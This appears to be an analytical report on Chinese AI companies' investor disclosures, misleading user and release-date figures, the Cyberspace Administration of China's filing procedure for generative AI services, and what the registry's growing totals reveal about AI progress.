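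Listed companies also have more to gain from an impressive launch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion before falling by nearly half, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). At the start of June, it was already planning to raise 15 billion yuan through a Shanghai listing, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). In July it offered new shares worth about $4 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to present its newest model favourably, though none of this suggests that Z.ai misdescribed GLM-5.2.

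### WuDao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters

A launch claim can be true and still provide little evidence of a model's ability. On 1 June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had, and news outlets outside China repeated the comparison as if it measured progress.

GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, whereas WuDao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model, used only some of its 1.75 trillion. If a tenth of them were active at a time, WuDao needed about as much computing per token as GPT-3. The announced parameter count didn't include the active share or the number of training tokens, so readers couldn't use it to estimate training compute, let alone ability. DeepSeek-V3, released three and a half years later, was far more capable than WuDao 2.0 with only 38%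 as many parameters.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed the next day. Z.ai's registered name was then Knowledge Atlas Technology. The 2025 figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), except for MiniMax's research spending, which comes from its draft prospectus. The 2026 figures come from Z.ai's interim results and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

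| | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB724m | RMB954m | $79m | $117m |
| Research and development | RMB3,180m | RMB2,131m | $180m (nine months) | $297m |
| Loss | RMB4,718m | RMB2,072m | $1,872m | $358m |
| Adjusted loss | RMB3,182m | RMB1,964m | $251m | $293m |

Z.ai spent about $317 million on research in the first half of 2026, close to what MiniMax spent. Both companies spent more than twice their revenue on research. MiniMax's research spending for the half-year was 53 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's training run.

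Neither company published the cost of any single model, but their accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of their research spending went on computing. MiniMax paid its employees $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, including shares. Even if all of that pay came out of the research budget, $228 million of the budget, or 77%, went on other things. The same calculation for Z.ai leaves RMB1,649 million, also 77%. At both companies, most of the remainder was probably spent on computing. MiniMax attributed the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training, and Z.ai attributed its own rise to model training.

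$228 million would buy 114 million GPU-hours at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. At V3's average speed, they would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 40 times V3's pre-training compute. The true total could be several times higher or lower, because MiniMax did not say which chips it rented or what it paid for them. That total would also include failed experiments and work on video, speech and music models, so it can't serve as an estimate of the compute for MiniMax M3, the language model the company released in that half-year.

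Capital spending is a worse guide to how much computing a company uses. Z.ai's fell by 84% in 2025, from RMB462 million to RMB75 million. The company explained that it had mostly switched from leasing equipment, which counts as capital spending, to buying computing as a service, which doesn't. The figure then rose to RMB391 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because Z.ai bought a company that owned property and equipment.

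Losses can mislead in a similar way. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, but its adjusted loss was $251 million. The adjustment removes share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities, including preferred shares held by early investors. As those shares became more valuable, accounting rules required MiniMax to record a loss, although it had paid no cash.

After the listings, the investors' special shares became ordinary ones and most of these paper losses disappeared. Z.ai's total loss in the first half of 2026 was 12.1% smaller than a year earlier, which The Standard headlined as "loss narrows", but its adjusted loss was 12.1% larger. MiniMax's total loss also shrank, by 11%, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. The adjusted figures are the better measure of how heavily these companies are spending.

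The revenue breakdown shows what customers were paying for. MiniMax, known abroad for its language models, earned 68% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from two other products: Hailuo AI and Talkie, an app for chatting with virtual characters (called Xingye in China). Sales to developers and businesses made up 29% of revenue in that period and 63% in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's API and open platform grew from 15% of its revenue to 87% in a year. Developers now pay both companies far more for access to their models than they did in 2025, which is better evidence of demand than a download count.

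Some figures in the results are harder to reconcile. Z.ai reported that token volume on its platform had grown more than 40 times since the start of 2026, while its average API price had doubled. Together, these figures imply that platform revenue had grown about 80 times. Z.ai earned about RMB27 million a month from its API and platform in the second half of 2025, so an 80-fold rise would have taken monthly revenue above RMB2 billion by late August. At that rate, the last four months of 2026 alone would bring in more than RMB8 billion, but analysts expected about RMB5 billion for the whole year, according to The Standard. The most likely explanation is that many of the tokens were free or heavily discounted.

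Filings occasionally contain technical details too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 320 billion total parameters, 18 billion of them active, and a training set on the scale of 30 trillion, presumably tokens. That implies about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Z.ai also wrote that it runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips and serves GLM-5.3-Flash entirely from domestic hardware. Both hardware statements concern inference, the work of answering users' requests, rather than training.

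Launch posts rarely mention legal trouble or the supply of computing. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax put the worst case in the film studios' lawsuit at $75 million, or $150,000 for each of about 500 registered works. It also disclosed that its five largest suppliers, mainly cloud companies, accounted for 62.5% of its purchases in the first nine months of 2025. These figures are specific and informative. MiniMax also warned investors that its training data might include material it had no permission to use, but this is weaker evidence because lawyers list every risk they can think of in case an investor later sues.

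### Accounts, active users and people

Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (January 2026) credited the city's leading AI models with 1.439 billion registered users, close to China's entire population of about 1.4 billion. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has published national surveys of internet use since 1997, counted 1.125 billion internet users in December 2025, of whom 602 million used generative AI (*第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, 2026).

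These figures can all be correct, because registered users are counted by account, not by person. Someone who signs up for three chatbots counts three times. If everyone in CNNIC's total, and nobody else, used Beijing's models, the city's figure would average 2.4 accounts per person. The city's figure may also include foreign users and abandoned accounts. Beijing Daily did not list the models it included or define a registered user, so the overlap cannot be calculated.

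MiniMax did publish its definitions, and the gap between them is large. The figures below are for the first nine months of 2025.

| Measure | MiniMax's total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 212.4 million | Every registered web account and every device that has ever activated an app |
| Monthly active users, on average | 27.6 million | Accounts that logged in and devices that did something in the app that month |
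| Paying users | 1.8 million | Customers who paid at least once in the nine months (developers had to spend $50) |

MiniMax's average number of monthly active users was only 13% of the number who had ever signed up. The company calculates that cumulative total by adding each period's new users and never subtracting those who leave, so it can't fall and can hide a product's decline. Cumulative users of the company's chatbot, also called MiniMax, rose from 13.5 million at the end of 2024 to 19.1 million in September 2025, while the chatbot's average monthly active users fell from 2.2 million to 1.4 million.

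Even monthly active user figures can overstate the number of people, since one person may be counted on both a phone and a laptop. MiniMax wrote near the start of its draft prospectus that it had served over 200 million "individual users", then acknowledged in a footnote that it couldn't guarantee each was a unique individual. The company probably added the footnote because of the threat of legal liability, but it still used the more flattering phrase first.

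Z.ai's user figures need the same care. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported more than 4 million registered users on its platform in March 2026. Elsewhere in the document, it described what appears to be the same group as 4 million "small and medium-sized enterprises and developers". Its coding subscription had 242,000 paying developers, about 6% of the 4 million.

CNNIC's 602 million is a better estimate of how many people use generative AI, but it doesn't measure how much they use it. Based on CNNIC's growth figures, people spent about 800 million hours in dedicated AI apps in December 2025. That is about 80 minutes per generative AI user for the month, and about 1% of the time people spent on short videos. Total use is higher because people also use AI inside other apps, such as search engines.

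### One model, several release dates

A model can have separate dates for its preview, general release, chatbot, API, weights and technical report. Company announcements usually treat one of these as the release date, and companies don't all choose the same one.

Before Z.ai officially released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, it put the model on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode anonymously, under the name Ox-Alpha. Users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. Z.ai did not give the anonymous test's start date. Someone who relied on the launch announcement would date the model too late, though perhaps only by a week or two.

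The difference was much larger for DeepSeek V4, whose general release came 111 days after its preview. If an American model had reached the same level of ability on 1 January 2026, DeepSeek's lag would be 113 days measured to the April preview and 224 days measured to the August release. The choice of date also affects the apparent speed of progress, since the gap between V3 and V4 was either 484 or 595 days.

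For questions about what people could do with Chinese AI, the best date is usually the first day outsiders could use the tested version. The preview date is wrong if the score belongs to the general release, because developers often keep training a model between the two. Comparisons between countries also need the same type of date for each. Using preview dates for American models and general release dates for Chinese ones would make China look further behind than it was.

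Dating models by the release of their weights causes a different problem, because closed models such as Qwen4-Max, one of China's most capable, would have no date. The measured lag would then depend on whichever open model came next.

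## How does a model get onto China's public list, and what does an entry record?

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in mainland China needs clearance from the CAC. Officials first test the service, mainly for forbidden content, and the CAC then adds a short entry to a public list. The written rules hardly mention the tests, because the CAC built the procedure on older rules for a different kind of software.

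### The rules behind the list

The older rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what people read. The rules created the algorithm registry, an online database run by the CAC. Article 24 gives a company ten working days after it starts a service to submit its details (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). If the submission is complete, officials must accept it within 30 working days. Companies must also carry out a security assessment, but these rules don't require them to get permission before launching.

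The next set of rules came out on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT. It covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Companies that provide this software have to use the same registry, and so do those that supply them with the technology. One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu has one as the provider of ERNIE's public app and website and another as the technical supporter of products for business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

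Seven government bodies then issued the interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules.

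In practice, the CAC tests a chatbot before launch, although Article 17, taken literally, would let a company launch it and file ten working days later. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Jiemian, a Chinese news site, reported that the first 11 models, including those of Baidu and ByteDance, had approval by 31 August 2023. The measures had taken effect 16 days earlier, so officials had very probably begun their reviews before the measures were in force.

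### Which services have to file

All three sets of rules use the phrase about public opinion and social mobilization, but none defines it, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The closest thing to a definition is in security rules from 2018, which apply the phrase to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and similar services, and to anything else that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people to engage in specific activities (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). The China Media Project explained at the time that the rules targeted services that could affect the news, set the public agenda or support collective action.

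Officials read the phrase broadly enough to cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. According to Han Kun, a service may qualify simply because it is open to unspecified users. A service sold only to businesses may also qualify, since a business may use the model to answer questions from its own customers. A trial version can count once it has enough testers, and an app built on another company's model can count too.

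Whether a service has to file therefore depends on who can use it, not how capable it is. Even a weak chatbot has to file if it is on a public website. A laboratory that trained the most capable model in China could stay off the list as long as it kept the model in-house.

Companies that skip the procedure risk having their apps removed from app stores. On 31 July 2023, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, citing the deep-synthesis rules. The CAC may also take down services that have not been filed, especially those with many users or illegal content, according to *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a chapter by lawyers at Fangda Partners.

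### Three procedures with similar names

Chinese officials use the word 备案 (filing) for two different procedures and 登记 (registration) for a third. News reports often mix them up.

| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Providers of recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | Providers of public generative AI services | Providers of public applications that call a filed model directly |
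| Who handles it | Mainly the central CAC | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Local CAC office |
| How demanding it is | Largely a formality | Documents and official tests, often several rounds | Similar documents and test accounts, but no security assessment report |
| What the provider receives | Algorithm filing number | Filing number | Online number (上线编号) |
| Where details appear | Registry website | Provincial notices, then the CAC list | Local notices |

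Chinese lawyers call the first two procedures a "dual" system, but they disagree on how the two fit together. According to Bit Wise, a company typically enters its algorithm in the registry first, and officials then ask it to complete the harder filing if its product is open to the public. Yin and colleagues write that when a product combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms, the model needs only the generative AI filing, and the other two parts need registry entries. But they also write that generative algorithms belong in the registry, which agrees with Bit Wise and the deep-synthesis rules. The maker of a public chatbot should probably expect to complete both procedures.

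Registration is the newest of the three and seems to have relieved an overloaded system. In the first half of 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering whether to reserve the full procedure for riskier models. By the end of that year, local offices had registered 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. A start-up that builds a homework helper on another company's filed model can now use this lighter procedure.

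### The filing procedure

An official guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps of a generative AI filing:

1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form calls for.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It hands over the documents and the accounts.
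5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If both pass, the office sends the case to the central CAC.
6. The central CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number and appears on the public list, while one that fails has to file afresh.

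The documents include a security assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also describes its training data and how its algorithm works. It must supply some test accounts with its extra content filters on and others with them off. Officials can use the unfiltered accounts to see what the model itself produces, and so whether the developer has trained it to give acceptable answers or relies only on filters.

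Adjusting the model can mean several rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start the process themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward paperwork. According to the Guangzhou guide, in Guangdong province the company starts the process and the province runs tests. Other provinces may work differently. Some lawyers also said that the CAC had outsourced tests to agencies, which they did not name. The CAC's 2017 rules on new technology in online news already allowed outside bodies to carry out security assessments.

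A finished model can't reach the Chinese public until its filing is complete. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In 2023, Han Kun said that even the easier algorithm filing took two to three months in practice, because officials often asked for more documents. The average doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and a company whose model keeps producing forbidden answers could wait much longer.

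### What officials test

The CAC doesn't publish its tests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the first consideration was content security, meaning whether the model produces politically forbidden or otherwise illegal material. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, gives some idea of the standard. It covers training data, the model and the provider's safeguards. It is not binding, as Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University noted in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, but it gives officials and companies a common reference.

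Under its thresholds, at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions should be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is also recommended rather than compulsory.

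A filing number shows that officials found a service acceptable under these requirements, which don't cover how well a model writes code or solves mathematics problems. One service can therefore be years behind another in ability even though both have valid numbers.

Officials don't publish test scores or the names of services that didn't pass. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can adjust its model and try again, although some companies may repeat this process for a long time. A service missing from the list may be stuck in review, or its developer may never have applied.

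### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, give conflicting accounts of the procedure. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. An entry on the list therefore shows that officials examined the service and allowed it to launch only if Sheehan's account is correct; if Zhang's is, it shows little more than that the company filed its paperwork.

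Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Their accounts support Sheehan's view. Companies gave officials access to their models before launch, and officials could keep a service offline until its answers satisfied them. The lawyers contradicted one another on details and described a procedure that kept changing, so the interviews alone would be weak evidence. But the Guangzhou guide also describes provincial tests and a central technical review. When a Mercedes-Benz service passed in 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) called it "approved for operation".

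Zhang's description still fits other parts of the system. Officials treat entry in the algorithm registry largely as a formality, and the local registration of applications is lighter than a full filing. Some of the confusion comes from the law, which uses the word "filing" for something that works like a licence, and "licence" is the more accurate word when a public chatbot runs on its developer's own model. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu Tianlong, 2025) describes how Chinese scholars also disagree about the legal nature of filing for recommendation algorithms.

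### What an entry contains

When the CAC published its first list on 2 April 2024, the entries included the model's name, the filing entity, the territory and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. The Mercedes-Benz service, with the details from Beijing's English announcement, looks like this under those headings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant |
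| Filing entity | Mercedes-Benz (China) Car Sales Service Co., Ltd. |
| Territory | Beijing |
| Filing number | A code that the company must display with the service |

These fields are not enough to show who built the underlying model. The Mercedes-Benz assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the ByteDance business that runs China's version of TikTok. Mercedes-Benz still completed a full filing, presumably because it had adapted the model rather than just calling it through an API. A listing therefore does not mean that the company trained a model from scratch. The fields also omit parameter count, training compute and whether the weights are open.

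The algorithm registry publishes slightly more. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that a public entry usually had six short fields, including the algorithm's basic principles and how it operates. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, says that the algorithm adds together search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remarked that an outsider could have guessed this. They also examined the registry's user manual and found that companies have to give officials far more information that isn't made public, including the name and source of every training dataset.

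A live application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or online number, either prominently or on its product details page, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Researchers can use these details to trace an app to the model behind it, which is hard to do from the app's marketing.

Developers seem to rarely amend their entries when they release a new version of a model. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, while DeepSeek alone added a new version to its list of releases in that period. The date of an entry therefore doesn't reliably show when the current version became available, and the version that officials tested may have been out of use for months.

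### Local notices and the central list

Provincial offices publish their own notices, often through WeChat public accounts, before the central CAC compiles them. Sina carried Beijing's notice of six newly filed services on 29 October 2026, under the headline *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*. The CAC published its compilation for September and October 22 days later, on 20 November. A service that completed its filing on 1 September could have taken 80 days to appear in it.

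The delay was longer in 2024, when the CAC updated its list in April and then not until August. It now updates the list about every two months, but the provincial notice is still the first place to look for the date a service got clearance.

People who combine the two kinds of notice have to avoid counting a service twice. The CAC also sometimes announces a small batch separately. It published seven phone-based services on 15 July 2026, then included them in its figures for July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

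### Phones and AI companions

Those seven were the first services in a new category, 手机端侧, which roughly means "on the phone". The term usually refers to AI that runs on the device rather than in a data centre. The CAC uses the label in its notices without defining it. The batch included services from Apple, Huawei, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia, according to TMTPost's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务备案信息*. Nubia's is called the Nubia Doubao model, after ByteDance's Doubao.

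Three more followed on 23 September, including "YOYO Claw", according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). On 9 November, Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed beneath Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The July clearance evidently did not cover those devices, so an entry can permit a service on one kind of hardware but not another.

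The other new category is humanlike interactive services, such as AI companions and virtual partners. Measures that took effect in July 2026 apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures generally do not cover customer service bots and work assistants, as Han Kun (2026) explained in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The final definition is narrower than the one in the CAC's December 2025 draft, which did not require the interaction to be sustained.

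A provider must submit a security assessment when it launches such a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Because a launch already triggers an assessment, the user thresholds matter mainly for services that were small or already running when the measures took effect. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one filing in this category. Companion apps were common well before then, and older ones may have filed as ordinary generative AI services, so we can't use the new label to count them.

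## What do the registry's totals say about AI progress?

The CAC's list is growing quickly, and Chinese newspapers often treat its growth as a sign of technical progress. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the CAC. Local offices had separately registered 955 applications.

The table's first figures come from *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The end-of-2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the June 2026 totals from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

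| Period | Services filed | Filed per month | Total filed at end of period | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | – | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 330 |
| January–June 2026 | 240 | 40 | 988 | 163 |
| July–October 2026 | 257 | 64 | 1,245 | 357 |

The CAC added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, about 61% more than the 309 it added in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure is based on a total of 611 on 1 November 2025, reported in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). The totals in successive 2026 notices add up exactly, and there is little reason to doubt them as counts of clearances.

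The registry's totals are misleading when read as counts of models. Cui used both "generative AI services" and "generative AI big models" for the same entries. Adding the two columns together would be a worse mistake, because a registered application by definition runs on a model already on the list.

### Two attempts to count everything

*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an April 2025 report by the research firm Trivium China, combined the CAC's published records into one spreadsheet of 3,739 entries from about 2,000 companies. Of these, 3,234 were deep-synthesis entries from the older algorithm registry and 505 were records of generative AI services. Trivium ran batch queries of state databases and found that 22% of entries had owners with ties to the state. It also had DeepSeek's model assign each entry to an industry, and checked 500 of the assignments by hand.

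Trivium warned of duplicates and small errors, and the text contains at least one error. It gives a total of 75 entries for the three state telecom companies, but its individual figures of 41, 38 and six add up to 85.

To find the serious developers, Trivium counted tools that a company offers to other businesses through an API and excluded consumer products built on such tools. That left 1,104 enterprise tools from about 650 companies. The filter is sensible but loose, because a company can sell API access to a mediocre model, or to an image generator that has little to do with language models.

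Three months after DeepSeek's R1 came out, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries in the registry, Tencent had 52 and the games company NetEase had 37. DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each. Alibaba's entries included a customer-service bot for one of its shopping sites and an algorithm that writes minutes of video calls. The number of entries seems to depend mostly on how many products and subsidiaries a company has, rather than on how advanced its AI is.

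Trivium's 505 generative AI records almost certainly include both filed services and registered applications, which would explain why they exceed the CAC's own total. Only 346 services had completed filing by 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The difference of 159 is close to the number of registered applications one would expect on that date. Registered applications rose from 105 at the end of 2024 to 233 on 30 June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), so at a steady pace there would have been about 169 at the end of March.

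If so, only 9% of Trivium's 3,739 entries were services that had completed the full generative AI filing. Trivium estimated that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 generative tools a month, but full filings averaged only 15 a month in the first quarter of 2025. Most of the growth was in the older registry, where entry is largely a formality.

*China's AI Landscape*, a later and larger analysis by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, examined more than 6,000 records from the same two databases, up to November 2025. It built partly on Trivium's spreadsheet, so the two analyses are not independent. The CAC's totals for filed services and registered applications together came to 917 at the start of November 2025, so roughly five in six of Qian's records were deep-synthesis entries.

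Qian divided the generative AI records into models that organisations had developed, either by training from scratch or by fine-tuning someone else's open model, and models that they had deployed unchanged, through an API or from downloaded weights. China Mobile had three models by this method, compared with 41 entries in Trivium's count. Trivium's figure is higher because it includes the company's ringtone generators, voice tools and chatbots in the older registry.

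Private companies dominated both of Qian's groups throughout, and state bodies mostly built specialised tools. The registry's data suit this comparison because the filer's name is one of the few things an entry reliably contains. Qian also found that the leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025. But they released many new versions that year, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so the drop in filings isn't evidence that their research slowed.

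### Why a rising total can mislead

The most serious fault in the totals is that they don't track model versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear under a single "DeepSeek" entry in the generative AI records, and Qian found that only a few developers had refiled updated models in the older registry, in 2022 and 2023. Most of what people call AI progress happens between versions in the same model family. DeepSeek's move from V3 to V4-Pro, for example, may not have added to the CAC's total.

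Entries also arrive late. Qian put the time from filing to approval at two to five months for a developed model and two to three months for a deployed one. A constant delay would only shift the series in time, but a changing delay distorts it. If companies submit 40 services a month and each waits four months, about 160 are in the queue. If officials then cut the wait to two months, the queue falls to 80, and an extra 80 services join the list during the changeover even though companies are building no more than before. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had sped up their procedure, so part of the rise in 2026 may have come from faster approvals.

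The filing procedure covers only services for the public in mainland China, so the registry omits internal tools, military research, overseas services and systems built for a single business client. Nobody can estimate from the registry how many systems this excludes.

The registry also counts light adaptations of existing models the same as original ones. Trivium found 971 entries with "large model" in the name and guessed that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama. It didn't test this, but its closer look at a few state companies supports the guess. PetroChina's oil and gas model relied on help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, while the dairy company Mengniu built a nutrition model with unnamed technology partners. State Grid announced that it would use DeepSeek to improve its own electricity model.

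Nor are all the entries Chinese. Apple's and Samsung's phone services are both on the list, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Cities that pay for filings

Local governments reward companies for completing the procedure. Qian reported one-off payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing in dozens of cities. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offered 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens.

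Qian compared these sums with the under $300,000 that DeepSeek reported spending on R1. That figure excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, so the comparison overstates the rewards relative to the cost of a frontier model. The rewards are still large relative to the cost of adapting one. At $2 per GPU-hour, Alibaba's two methods of post-training a small Qwen3 model would have cost about $36,000 and $3,600. Even the smallest reward would cover the chip rental for either method, though not the wages of the staff who prepare the filing.

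Hangzhou's threshold, as Qian describes it, is strangely low. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's average speed, that would take less than 350 GPU-hours and cost about $700 in chip time. The city presumably attached other conditions, or the threshold may have been 10 billion parameters.

A payment of 5 million yuan matters little to a leading laboratory, since MiniMax spent about 400 times as much on research in the first half of 2026. But it could determine whether, and in which city, a small company files a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. Subsidies therefore probably inflate the number of minor entries much more than important ones.

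It is unknown how much the rewards inflate the registry's total. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu account for about 80% of entries in both analyses. They can afford the most generous rewards, but they also have most of the engineers and big technology companies, so they would lead even without rewards.

Cities also use the totals as a scorecard. In January 2026, Beijing Daily reported that Beijing had more than 200 filed models, or 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications. It put the city's share of the two combined at 35%. Those 147 applications were 34% of the national total at the end of 2025. A combined share can't be higher than both of the separate shares, so the city probably mixed national figures from different dates.

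### Did DeepSeek-R1 show up in the data?

The best argument for using the registry to follow progress is that filings rose after R1's release in January 2025. Qian found a surge in deployed models about three months later and in developed models about six months later. This timing is plausible because a company can quickly connect its app to a finished model, whereas fine-tuning one takes longer and the review that follows can be slower.

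The CAC's totals allow a rough check. The August 2025 total of 538 used below comes from the state newspaper Economic Daily, and the early 2026 additions come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

| Period | Services filed | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 44 | 15 |
| April–June 2025 | 93 | 31 |
| July–August 2025 | 99 | 50 |
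| September–October 2025 | 73 | 37 |
| November–December 2025 | 137 | 69 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 60 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 |

Filings in July and August 2025 ran at more than three times the rate of the first quarter, which fits Qian's six months, but the first quarter was unusually slow. The CAC added 114 services between August and December 2024, or at least 23 a month, so the rate in spring 2025 was only modestly higher than in the previous autumn.

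Filings followed a similar path in 2026, starting slowly and reaching 2.6 times the January–February rate by July and August. DeepSeek's V4 preview can't explain most of that rise, because it came out on 24 April and a service built on it would have needed until late June to get through even a two-month review. The rise seems at least partly seasonal, perhaps because of a rush to finish before the end of the year followed by the Spring Festival holiday. Two years are too few to measure a seasonal pattern, but they cast doubt on the idea that R1 caused the whole surge in 2025.

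R1 very likely caused some of the surge. Its weights were free to download, and Qian notes separate reports of companies rushing to adopt it. To that extent, the surge is evidence of diffusion, the spread of a new technology from its inventor to others. It would be fast diffusion if other companies had officially cleared products using R1 within a few months of its release. Researchers could study this better by tracing which cleared apps display DeepSeek's name.

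The surge provides very little evidence about the frontier. R1 was the actual advance, but it added no new entry because DeepSeek was already on the list. The new entries came from organisations that were using R1 or trying to catch up with it. A researcher who watched only the totals would have noticed a change in the summer, without learning which model had caused it or how good that model was. In 2026, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models. The totals can't measure a gap of that size because they respond up to six months late.

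### Other counts of Chinese models

Other published counts are larger. China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, according to figures from that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported in China Daily's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025). The count probably comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute whose industry statistics appear in the same article. The technology news site 36Kr had put the number of Chinese models at 305 in May 2024.

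The two counts of Chinese models probably included different things. If they had followed the same rule, the number of models would have grown fivefold in 14 months. The number of filed services grew much more slowly, from 188 in August 2024 to just over 490 in July 2025.

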